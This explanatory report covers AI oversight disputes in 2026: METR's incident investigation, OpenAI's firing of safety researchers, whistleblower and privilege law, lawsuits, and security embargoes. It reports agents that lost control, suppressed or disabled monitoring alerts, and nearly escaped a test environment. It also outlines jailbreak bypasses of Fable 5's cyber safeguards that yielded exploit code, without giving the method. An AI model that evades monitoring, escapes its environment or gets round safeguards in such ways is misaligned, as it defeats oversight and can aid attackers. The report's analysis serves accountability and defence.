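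The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could no longer access it either. The Decoder reported that METR wanted investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models, read full transcripts and interview staff. OpenAI provided the transcripts and interviews. Without being able to rerun the model, the investigators could not change its instructions and see whether it behaved differently.

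OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, except a broad description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property rather than public safety. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also withheld some figures and part of one agent's name for the same reason.

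METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except what the text notes. Readers can't check this, but METR would have had to lie to hide an important redaction.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, so a reader might reasonably trust the report's findings more than its tone.

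### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation. Mikita Balesni also worked on it for OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI dismissed all three around the end of September.

When The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the firings on October 1, OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On October 9, the company added that a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over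 AI risks*, 2026).

OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Korbak wrote, "Talking to METR was my job," and said that OpenAI had told him orally, but not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was the way he had communicated with METR.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They wrote that the investigation had no precedent, that "internal policies were being developed in real time", and that Korbak had made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time.

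Balesni had been working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

Wang's case, by her account, did not involve an evaluator. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT failed to. She then accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes.

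Korbak's account and OpenAI's are partly compatible. OpenAI may have wanted Korbak to talk to METR and still have objected to what he shared or how he shared it. His reply that this was his job shows that he had a legitimate purpose, but not that he stayed within his permission. OpenAI's denial that it punished anyone for speaking out could also be true even if it dismissed someone over a conversation about safety.

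The two sides disagree more directly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues describe rules that were still taking shape. If the letter is right, OpenAI would need to explain how Korbak could have known he was breaking the rules. Balesni's editing is evidence of care, but he may still have misjudged what was sensitive or lacked the authority to decide.

OpenAI's public statements in October did not include the records that could resolve this:

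- **The policies in force that summer, with their dates.** They would show whether the rules were clear at the time.
- **Korbak's messages to METR and the full agreement between METR and OpenAI.** They would show whether he shared something off limits, used the wrong channel or did neither.
- **Balesni's materials before and after editing, with his managers' replies.** They would show what he removed and whether anyone approved the result.
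- **The email logs and Wang's requests to IT.** They could confirm or contradict most of her account.
- **OpenAI's response to similar breaches by employees outside the safety teams.** If those employees received only warnings, OpenAI's denial would be harder to believe.

OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish these records, including its former employees' privacy and the sensitivity of the material. Neither is a good reason to keep them from the Safety and Security Committee, which was one of the bodies the researchers wrote to. The committee could read the records in confidence and then say publicly whether the rules were clear and whether contact with METR played a part.

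OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI said the security concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. The company then had two years to write rules on what employees may send to outside researchers and who must check it first.

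OpenAI may have dismissed the three researchers lawfully even if they followed every rule. California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, unless a contract or a specific law prevents it.

### Whom whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers. It protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. Korbak and Balesni probably qualified, and Wang may have. An engineer in another department who came across a hidden test result might not qualify, and independent contractors don't.

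The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. The employee must also report to a recipient listed in the law, which includes the state attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and other covered employees who can investigate or fix the problem.

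A private evaluator such as METR is not on that list. Among government testers, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is presumably a federal authority, but the UK AI Security Institute is not. A company director probably counts as someone with authority over the employee. It's unclear whether a trustee who can replace directors but can't give employees instructions also counts, so a cautious employee wouldn't rely on it.

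Other laws cover more employees but have similar limits. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report suspected violations of the law. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so it could apply if a listed developer lied to investors about a model's safety. No federal equivalent of SB 53 is in force, but the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover AI workers nationwide.

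| | Who is protected | What they may report | Outside recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | Suspected violations of law | Government and law enforcement agencies, public bodies holding an inquiry |
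| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | Suspected shareholder fraud | Federal agencies, Congress |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and independent contractors | AI-related violations, serious public dangers, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress |

All four also protect reports to a supervisor or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. None names private evaluators or trustees. A lawyer might argue that an evaluator the company has invited to investigate counts as someone inside the company. That argument would be difficult to make about METR, which doesn't work for the companies it evaluates.

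The bigger problem is that whistleblower laws protect people who report danger or wrongdoing, and most conversations with an evaluator aren't reports of either. For everyday cooperation, such as explaining how a test works, an employee has to rely on the company's permission.

An employee who thinks the company is hiding a catastrophic danger from its evaluator would be safer telling the attorney general than telling the evaluator. Talking to a lawyer first is also fairly safe. Federal trade secret law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

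The three researchers might still have a claim under SB 53 if they had warned their managers of a catastrophic danger. They would have to show that the warning contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

In 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies asked for broader protection in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat published in full. They wanted companies to offer an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. METR would fit that last description well. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were too narrow because they focus on illegal conduct, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

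SB 53 adopted part of this idea. Large developers must let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, and must pass the reports to their officers and directors at least every three months. The law did not add independent experts as recipients. An evaluator might understand a worrying transcript sooner than a state lawyer. But if the law protected disclosure to anyone who claimed to be an evaluator, an employee could hand dangerous material to a group with poor security or ties to a competitor. Lawmakers could avoid this by approving particular evaluators and requiring them to keep such material secure.

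### Whether the dismissals discourage employees

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals, and how OpenAI had talked about them, had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang warned that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

Employees may plausibly fear talking to outside evaluators, because they know that OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact but not exactly what he did wrong. They can't tell which conversations are safe, so some would probably say less than the rules allow. The dismissal would be useful if it only made people more careful with dangerous files, so whether the fear is harmful depends on which conversations employees now avoid.

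The evidence so far is thin. The three have friends at OpenAI who may have confided in them, but they also have a dispute with the company. They worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but in November the company signed an agreement with METR and three other evaluators. The agreement shows that OpenAI is still willing to provide access, but not how openly its employees talk with evaluators.

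Evaluators could measure this by recording how many employees they ask to interview, how many agree, how long written answers take, and how often someone volunteers a problem. A fall after September 2026 at OpenAI but not at other developers would support the researchers' claim. An anonymous survey could show whether employees had avoided conversations they believed the rules allowed.

Detecting a change in employees' willingness to be interviewed would require a fairly large sample. If 18 of 20 employees agreed to an interview before the dismissals and 13 of 20 agreed afterwards, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight even if willingness had not changed. METR's August investigation involved only nine researchers, so evaluators would probably need to combine several investigations. They would also have to account for the unusual circumstances of the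 August investigation, since employees may talk more freely in an emergency than in a routine review.

OpenAI can make the rules clearer before this evidence is available. Korbak and colleagues asked it to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and it could do so without admitting fault over the dismissals.

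## Legal privilege, trade secrets and court disclosure

A developer's lawyers may object to a conversation with an outside overseer even after managers have approved it. They may warn that showing someone a file could waive legal privilege, give away a trade secret or create evidence for an opponent in court. A company is usually legally free to take these risks with its own information.

Suppose the invented company's chief lawyer refuses to show the five trustees the biological transcripts. The lawyer says the transcripts are "privileged" because the testers sent them to the legal department.

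### What privilege covers

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. The Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. If a manager emails a lawyer to ask whether releasing a model would break the law, the email is privileged, but any test results attached to it are not, because otherwise a company could hide any record by sending it to a lawyer.

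Work-product protection covers material that a party, its lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. An opponent can sometimes get the factual parts by showing that it has a substantial need for them and no other reasonable way to obtain the information. Courts protect the lawyers' own opinions much more strongly.

A capability test will rarely qualify for either protection. The hypothetical company ran its tests to decide whether it could safely release the model, and would have needed them even if nobody sued.

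### Capital One and the data-breach cases

No court appears to have ruled on whether capability tests are privileged. The closest precedents concern companies that suffered a data breach, had their lawyers hire an expert to investigate, and then tried to keep the report from the people suing them. The best known is *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia.

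A breach at Capital One in March 2019 exposed the data of 106 million applicants. The bank already had a contract with the cybersecurity firm Mandiant for help with such incidents, and its outside law firm then engaged Mandiant to investigate this one. Customers began suing on July 30, and Mandiant finished its report in September. According to the law firm Willkie (2020), the report went to the bank's legal department, its board, about fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm.

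Capital One refused to give the report to the customers, claiming work-product protection. It had to show that Mandiant would not have written substantially the same report without the prospect of litigation. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, it failed partly because the earlier contract already called for a report and partly because so many people outside the legal team received it. The bank also did not reclassify Mandiant's fees as a legal expense until December, months after the work.

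In May 2020, a magistrate judge ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's data breach report, even though the bank had apparently followed standard practice in hiring Mandiant through lawyers, as Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* (2020) points out. A district judge upheld the order on June 25, according to the National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute*. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* groups the ruling with two earlier cases, *Dominion Dental* and *Premera*, in which judges were also sceptical of such privilege claims.

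Companies have won some of these disputes. In a 2017 case about the credit bureau Experian, a federal judge in California protected a Mandiant report from disclosure, partly because Experian had not given the full version to its incident response team. This is a poor example for AI safety work, because a developer that followed it would keep a report on a dangerous model from the engineers who could fix the problem.

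Capability tests differ from the Capital One case because a developer testing an unreleased model usually has no particular lawsuit in mind, while Capital One could point to lawsuits that had already started. The developer's claim to work-product protection would therefore be even weaker than Capital One's. A report on something that has already gone wrong, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, is much closer to Mandiant's report.

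Privilege doesn't depend on how dangerous a document is. A biological transcript could do far more harm than a report on a bank's security, but a judge would deal with that danger by restricting who could read the transcript.

The rulings also come from federal courts, while the main 2026 lawsuits against AI developers are in California's state courts. California completely protects a lawyer's written opinions and legal research, even when no lawsuit is expected. When a report serves both business and legal purposes, California courts ask which purpose was dominant. The invented company's transcripts would probably fail that test too.

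The most important difference is that Capital One's customers were its opponents in court, while the trustees want to read the transcripts in confidence. A company may show the trustees even a privileged document if it accepts the risk of waiving privilege.

### Sharing legal advice with overseers

Suppose the file also contains a lawyer's memo on whether the company would be liable if the model helped in an attack. This memo is privileged. A director can normally read it because the board is part of the client, but a trustee may count as an outsider.

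Under California law, a client who voluntarily discloses a significant part of a privileged communication usually waives the privilege, unless the disclosure was reasonably necessary for the purpose for which the client consulted the lawyer. The company could argue that it wanted advice on releasing the model and that the trustees had to rule on the model first. That argument is plausible, but no court appears to have considered it for a trust like Anthropic's.

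METR is an outside evaluator, so showing it the memo would probably waive attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection is harder to lose. A company usually keeps it after sharing material with a friendly outsider who promises confidentiality, but not after sharing it with an opponent.

Government testers pose a particular problem because their government may later become the developer's legal opponent. In *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004), a company had given federal authorities its lawyers' report on an internal investigation under a confidentiality agreement. A California appeals court held that the company had waived attorney-client privilege and work-product protection, and could not withhold the report from private plaintiffs.

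The simplest solution is to keep legal advice in a separate document. The company can then withhold that document and give the trustees the transcripts, scores and test method. If the chief lawyer still claims that the transcripts are privileged, the trustees can ask which pages contain legal advice.

### Why trade secrecy rarely justifies refusal

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't easily discover it. A new training method could easily qualify. A finding that a model is dangerous is less likely to qualify, because keeping it secret mainly protects the company's reputation.

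The owner of a trade secret can share it without losing legal protection. Manufacturers routinely show secret designs to suppliers who have agreed to keep them confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that owners lose their rights when they disclose a secret to people who have no obligation to protect it. A trustee or evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement has that obligation.

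A company worried about trade secrets should negotiate an agreement that identifies the material, limits its use to the review and requires the overseer to return it. The agreement can also restrict what the overseer publishes, as OpenAI's agreement with METR did. The agreement should not expire while the information is still valuable, because some courts have held that trade secret protection ended when the agreement did.

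A confidentiality agreement can't stop an evaluator from carrying know-how to a competitor, and the developer may struggle to prove it. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees.

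That case concerned people who changed jobs, but a developer could face the same difficulty if its evaluator later worked for a rival. The developer could reasonably show evaluators only what they need to know about its training methods, and agree with them on a waiting period before they do similar work for a competitor. These precautions don't justify hiding the biological transcripts from trustees who work for no other AI company.

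The Defend Trade Secrets Act also provides the immunity for confidential reports to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official. The immunity applies under state trade secret law too, and extends to court filings under seal. It covers any individual, so it would protect a trustee who probably falls outside SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from that person under the Act. An advisor's consulting agreement should therefore include the notice.

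But the immunity doesn't cover a report to METR or the UK AI Security Institute, because their staff aren't US officials. It also doesn't cover a report of a danger that involves no violation of law, and it doesn't excuse a breach of export controls or classification rules.

### The 2026 lawsuits and federal demands

Most of a developer's safety records are not privileged, and an opponent in court can obtain them. Through discovery, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Trade secrecy doesn't usually prevent this. Regulators can make similar demands before they sue.

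Three matters could expose developers' safety records in this way:

| | Who is making the demands | What they want | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI | State Attorney General Rob Bonta | Changes to OpenAI's practices, repayment of money and civil penalties | Bonta sued on November 16, 2026 |
| Federal inquiry | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and others | The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, 2026 |
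| Nonprofits v. five developers | Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI | A halt to new models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | The groups sued on November 12, 2026 |

As of early December, there was no reported ruling in either lawsuit.

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. It describes OpenAI's response to his subpoenas as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen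 messages to outsiders.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has found. It also said it had published detailed reports on the Hugging Face incident and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Both statements could be true even if OpenAI withheld records that Bonta was entitled to see, though his account is still only an allegation.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted each customer whom OpenAI misled as a violation by both defendants, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The records could therefore affect the size of the penalty as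 well as who wins.

CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported the FTC's first demands in October, as part of an inquiry that is not a lawsuit. The demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi's (2026) *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Individuals at other AI companies have also received demands to testify.

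The nonprofits accuse the five developers of endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. If the lawsuit reaches discovery, the groups could seek internal test results from all five companies.

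### How a protective order works

A judge can limit who sees the documents in a lawsuit by issuing a protective order. The parties usually mark each document with a confidentiality level. The strictest common level, "attorneys' eyes only", restricts a document to the other side's outside lawyers and to experts who have signed an agreement to obey the order. The lawyers and experts must usually return or destroy their copies when the case ends.

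This would be especially important in the nonprofits' case because the defendants compete with one another, and without such an order Anthropic's test methods could reach engineers at Google. If a transcript contained weapons information, a judge could go further and have one biologist acceptable to both sides read it at the developer's office and report on it.

Protective orders don't remove every risk. A law firm's computers may be easier to break into than the developer's, and sharing material with a foreign expert may still require an export licence. Secrecy is also harder to maintain at trial, because California presumes court records are open and a judge must find an overriding reason to seal them. A judge should accept the risk of spreading weapons instructions as such a reason, but not the risk of embarrassing a company.

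Documents that companies produce under the FTC's compulsory demands are exempt from public records requests under federal law, but the agency may share them with Congress and other law enforcement agencies.

In a lawsuit, a company may have to show its transcripts to the opposing side's expert under a protective order. The company would then find it hard to explain why its own trustees could not read them under equally strict conditions.

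### Whether companies should write less down

The hypothetical company's chief lawyer might instead suggest that the testers describe the transcripts to the trustees by phone, so that there is no written briefing for an opponent to obtain in a lawsuit.

Developers have reason to fear that their own statements will be used against them in court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents running inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites its later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on executives' public warnings, a Google DeepMind paper and Anthropic's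 statement to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Being open about risk can also anger a jury. The economist W. Kip Viscusi reported in 2000 that mock jurors tended to punish a company more severely if it had analysed the costs and benefits of a safety measure before deciding against it. A developer that records why it accepted a risk might therefore pay more in damages than one that never considered the risk.

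However, phone briefings offer less protection than the lawyer might expect. An opponent can question the testers and trustees under oath about what they said, and the FTC is already demanding testimony as well as documents. If the witnesses remember a call differently, the company has no written briefing to show who is right. An opponent can also demand the transcripts from the company, whether or not a trustee has read them. Sharing the transcripts with trustees mainly adds the trustees' notes and emails to the evidence.

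Deleting the transcripts would be worse, because a company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Google failed to do so in an antitrust case brought by the games company Epic. It had let employees' chats disappear after 24 hours by default, and the judge told jurors they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case. The jury found against Google in December 2023.

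An undocumented risk decision is also harder to defend. The Delaware Supreme Court counted it against Blue Bell's directors that the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. If the hypothetical trustees conclude that the model is below the threshold and it later helps someone make a weapon, they will want a record of the evidence they read, the objections they considered and their reasons, because without one an honest explanation may look made up after the fact.

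This argument is strongest for a company that decides carefully. A company that ignores a clear warning may be better off in court if nobody wrote the warning down, which gives trustees good reason to be suspicious when a lawyer recommends phone briefings. Trustees also can't check a test well by phone, because they hear a summary of the transcript instead of examining it themselves.

The company can reduce its legal risk without hiding evidence. Testers can separate results from speculation, keep guesses about liability out of their messages, and correct mistakes with a dated note. The trustees can record their questions, their decision and their reasons without copying dangerous instructions into the minutes.

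### A limited legal shield for safety findings

Legislators could reduce the fear of lawsuits by protecting some safety findings from use in court. Developers would still be liable for harm, but the protection would restrict the evidence that others could use to prove it. The RISE Act, a broader bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would instead give developers immunity from some civil lawsuits if they published certain technical information.

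Three existing laws or programmes protect different kinds of disclosure:

- **Aviation.** Pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally can't use these reports to punish them, except for accidents and crimes.
- **Patient safety.** The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects analyses that hospitals prepare for and send to approved safety organisations. It doesn't protect the original medical records.
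- **Banking.** A bank can give privileged documents to its federal supervisors without waiving the privilege against anyone else.

The banking rule would be the easiest to adapt. Legislators could specify that showing a privileged document to an approved evaluator, a government tester or a trustee with a formal oversight role doesn't waive the privilege. That would solve the problem in *McKesson* without hiding any record that an opponent could otherwise obtain. It would cover only legal advice and litigation material, but these are the documents for which waiver is a real concern.

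NASA's programme is a weaker precedent. Removing a name can protect a pilot because there are many thousands of pilots, but there are so few leading AI developers that a reader could often identify one from the details of its model. The programme also protects individuals who admit mistakes, while a developer's test results usually concern the company's own conduct. The closer equivalent would be a confidential system for employees to report near-misses, such as an agent that almost escaped its test environment.

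The patient safety law usefully distinguishes analysis from records. A similar law for AI could protect an evaluator's candid comments or a trustee's written questions while leaving transcripts, scores and incident logs open to discovery. It would have to define these categories carefully. Hospitals have argued that the patient safety law protects reports that state rules already require them to make, and state courts have disagreed. Developers would probably argue the same about the risk assessments that SB 53 requires.

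A shield would also need exceptions for crimes and for deceiving the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models. If the shield covered test results and incident logs, he could lose the evidence he needs to compare OpenAI's public assurances with its staff's findings.

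## Embargoes on unpatched security flaws

A legal shield would protect a safety finding from a developer's opponents in court. The software flaw in the invented file must be kept secret from nearly everyone, but only until the software's maker has fixed it. The five trustees can reasonably ask how long this embargo will last and what they may learn before it ends.

### From report to publication

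Security researchers usually handle a new flaw through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a process described in the international standards ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111. The finder reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software. The maintainer confirms the flaw, judges how much damage an attacker could do with it, and then writes and tests a patch to fix it. The maintainer then releases the patch with a notice urging users to install it. The finder often waits a few more weeks before publishing the technical details, because many users are slow to update.

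When Claude found a flaw in Mozilla's Firefox browser, one Anthropic researcher confirmed it on a separate system and two colleagues checked it. They then sent Mozilla a report with a proposed patch. By that time Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk.

If a maintainer doesn't respond, or the flaw affects many companies' products, the finder can turn to a coordinator. The best known, CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this work since 1988. By default it publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, even if no patch exists, so a maintainer can't keep a flaw secret by ignoring it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the software industry's usual limit as 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner.

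Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the company's disclosure deadlines for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. Anthropic will aim to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or when a patch comes out if that is earlier. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. When a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It normally withholds the full technical details for 30 days after a patch.

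### Who holds the secret and who can fix it

An overseer might hear about three kinds of flaw, and the usual embargo suits only one of them well.

| | Who holds the secret | Who can fix it | What ends the embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weakness in the developer's own security | The developer and whoever reported it | The developer | A repair, and often the developer's consent to publish |
| A way round a model's safeguards (a bypass, or "jailbreak") | The finder and any developer the finder has told | Each affected developer, usually only in part | Often nothing definite |
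| A flaw in someone else's software | The finder and the maintainer | The maintainer, after which users must install the patch | A patch or a deadline |

A developer has the most control over news of its own weaknesses and the strongest motive to withhold it. In the rules for its security reporting programme, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish what they find, but asks them not to reveal even a flaw's existence until it has confirmed in writing that they may. This is sensible while the flaw is unpatched, but it also lets the company influence when criticism of it appears.

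A bypass of a model's safeguards is harder to repair than a software bug. A programmer can usually correct a bug without affecting the rest of the program. But a model that can find flaws for a programmer to repair can also find them for an attacker, and the two may ask for help in similar words. Developers therefore add classifiers, but a stricter classifier blocks more honest programmers as well as more attackers. Someone may still get past it with a different approach, and the same bypass may work on a competitor's model.

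### Project Glasswing and the unpatched flaws

Anthropic's largest embargo concerns flaws in other people's software. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of companies a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 flaws of that severity to maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75.

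On its public dashboard, Anthropic gives these figures for open-source software as of November 2, covering flaws of every severity:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws they knew about, or 1.7% of everything on the list. The first figure measures how quickly maintainers work, while the second is low mostly because few findings have been checked. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, used the full list when it calculated, five months into the project, that maintainers had fixed only 0.8%.

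The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic says the backlog exists because people must check, report and repair each flaw, and that some maintainers have asked it to slow down. This explanation is credible, since volunteers maintain much of this software and a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. These delays also mean that the new 30-day limit could often expire before a patch is ready.

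Delays before flaws are reported to maintainers are less visible. Of the 6,009 flaws that the outside firms confirmed, Anthropic had sent only 1,862 to maintainers after that review. (The other 3,225 reports went to maintainers directly, without the review.) Some of the remaining 4,147 were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. In April it promised to publish certain flaws within 135 days of reporting them, but a deadline of that kind doesn't start until a flaw is reported.

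### How Anthropic proved what it could not describe

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) withheld the details of these flaws and published cryptographic commitments to them instead. They acknowledged in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that withholding the details made some of their claims difficult to verify.

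A commitment relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns any document into a short string of letters and digits. Anthropic used one called SHA-3. The version it used in April turns "abc" into a 56-character string beginning e642824c, and an empty document into one beginning 6b4e0342. Changing one letter of a document produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to find a second document with the same string.

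Suppose a company writes a report on an unpatched flaw and publishes the report's hash on March 1. The software's maker releases a patch in May, and the company then publishes the report. Anyone can compute its hash. If the result matches the hash published in March, the company had that exact report on March 1.

A matching hash doesn't show that the report is true. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files behind their hashes could even be empty. Hashing a short, predictable statement also reveals the statement. If the company published the hash of either "the model crossed the threshold" or "the model did not cross the threshold", an outsider could hash both sentences and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the document before hashing it prevents this.

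A company could also commit to thousands of weak findings and reveal only the impressive ones. Anthropic makes this harder by keeping every hash in a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on November 2. According to *About this dashboard*, Anthropic never removes a hash, and it marks withdrawn entries. But the date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared online. Only an independent copy of the ledger proves that a hash existed on a given day.

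An overseer can learn more from the ledger than the public can. The trustees could pick 30 entries at random and have a security expert inspect the documents behind them. The expert would check that each document matches its hash, describes a real flaw and went to the maintainer on the stated date, but would not tell the trustees what the flaws are. If a tenth of the entries were worthless, the chance that a sample of 30 contained none of them would be only about 4% (0.9^30).

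### The Fable 5 bypass

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards against cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that on the same day, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute wrote publicly that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal bypass, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Davies did not publish the method.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a different bypass and promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). He did so that day. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

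The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The export directive followed that evening.

They also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. It repeated that other models could find the same flaws, and added that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and concluded that the bypass had reached only this safety margin.

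David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. He said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026).

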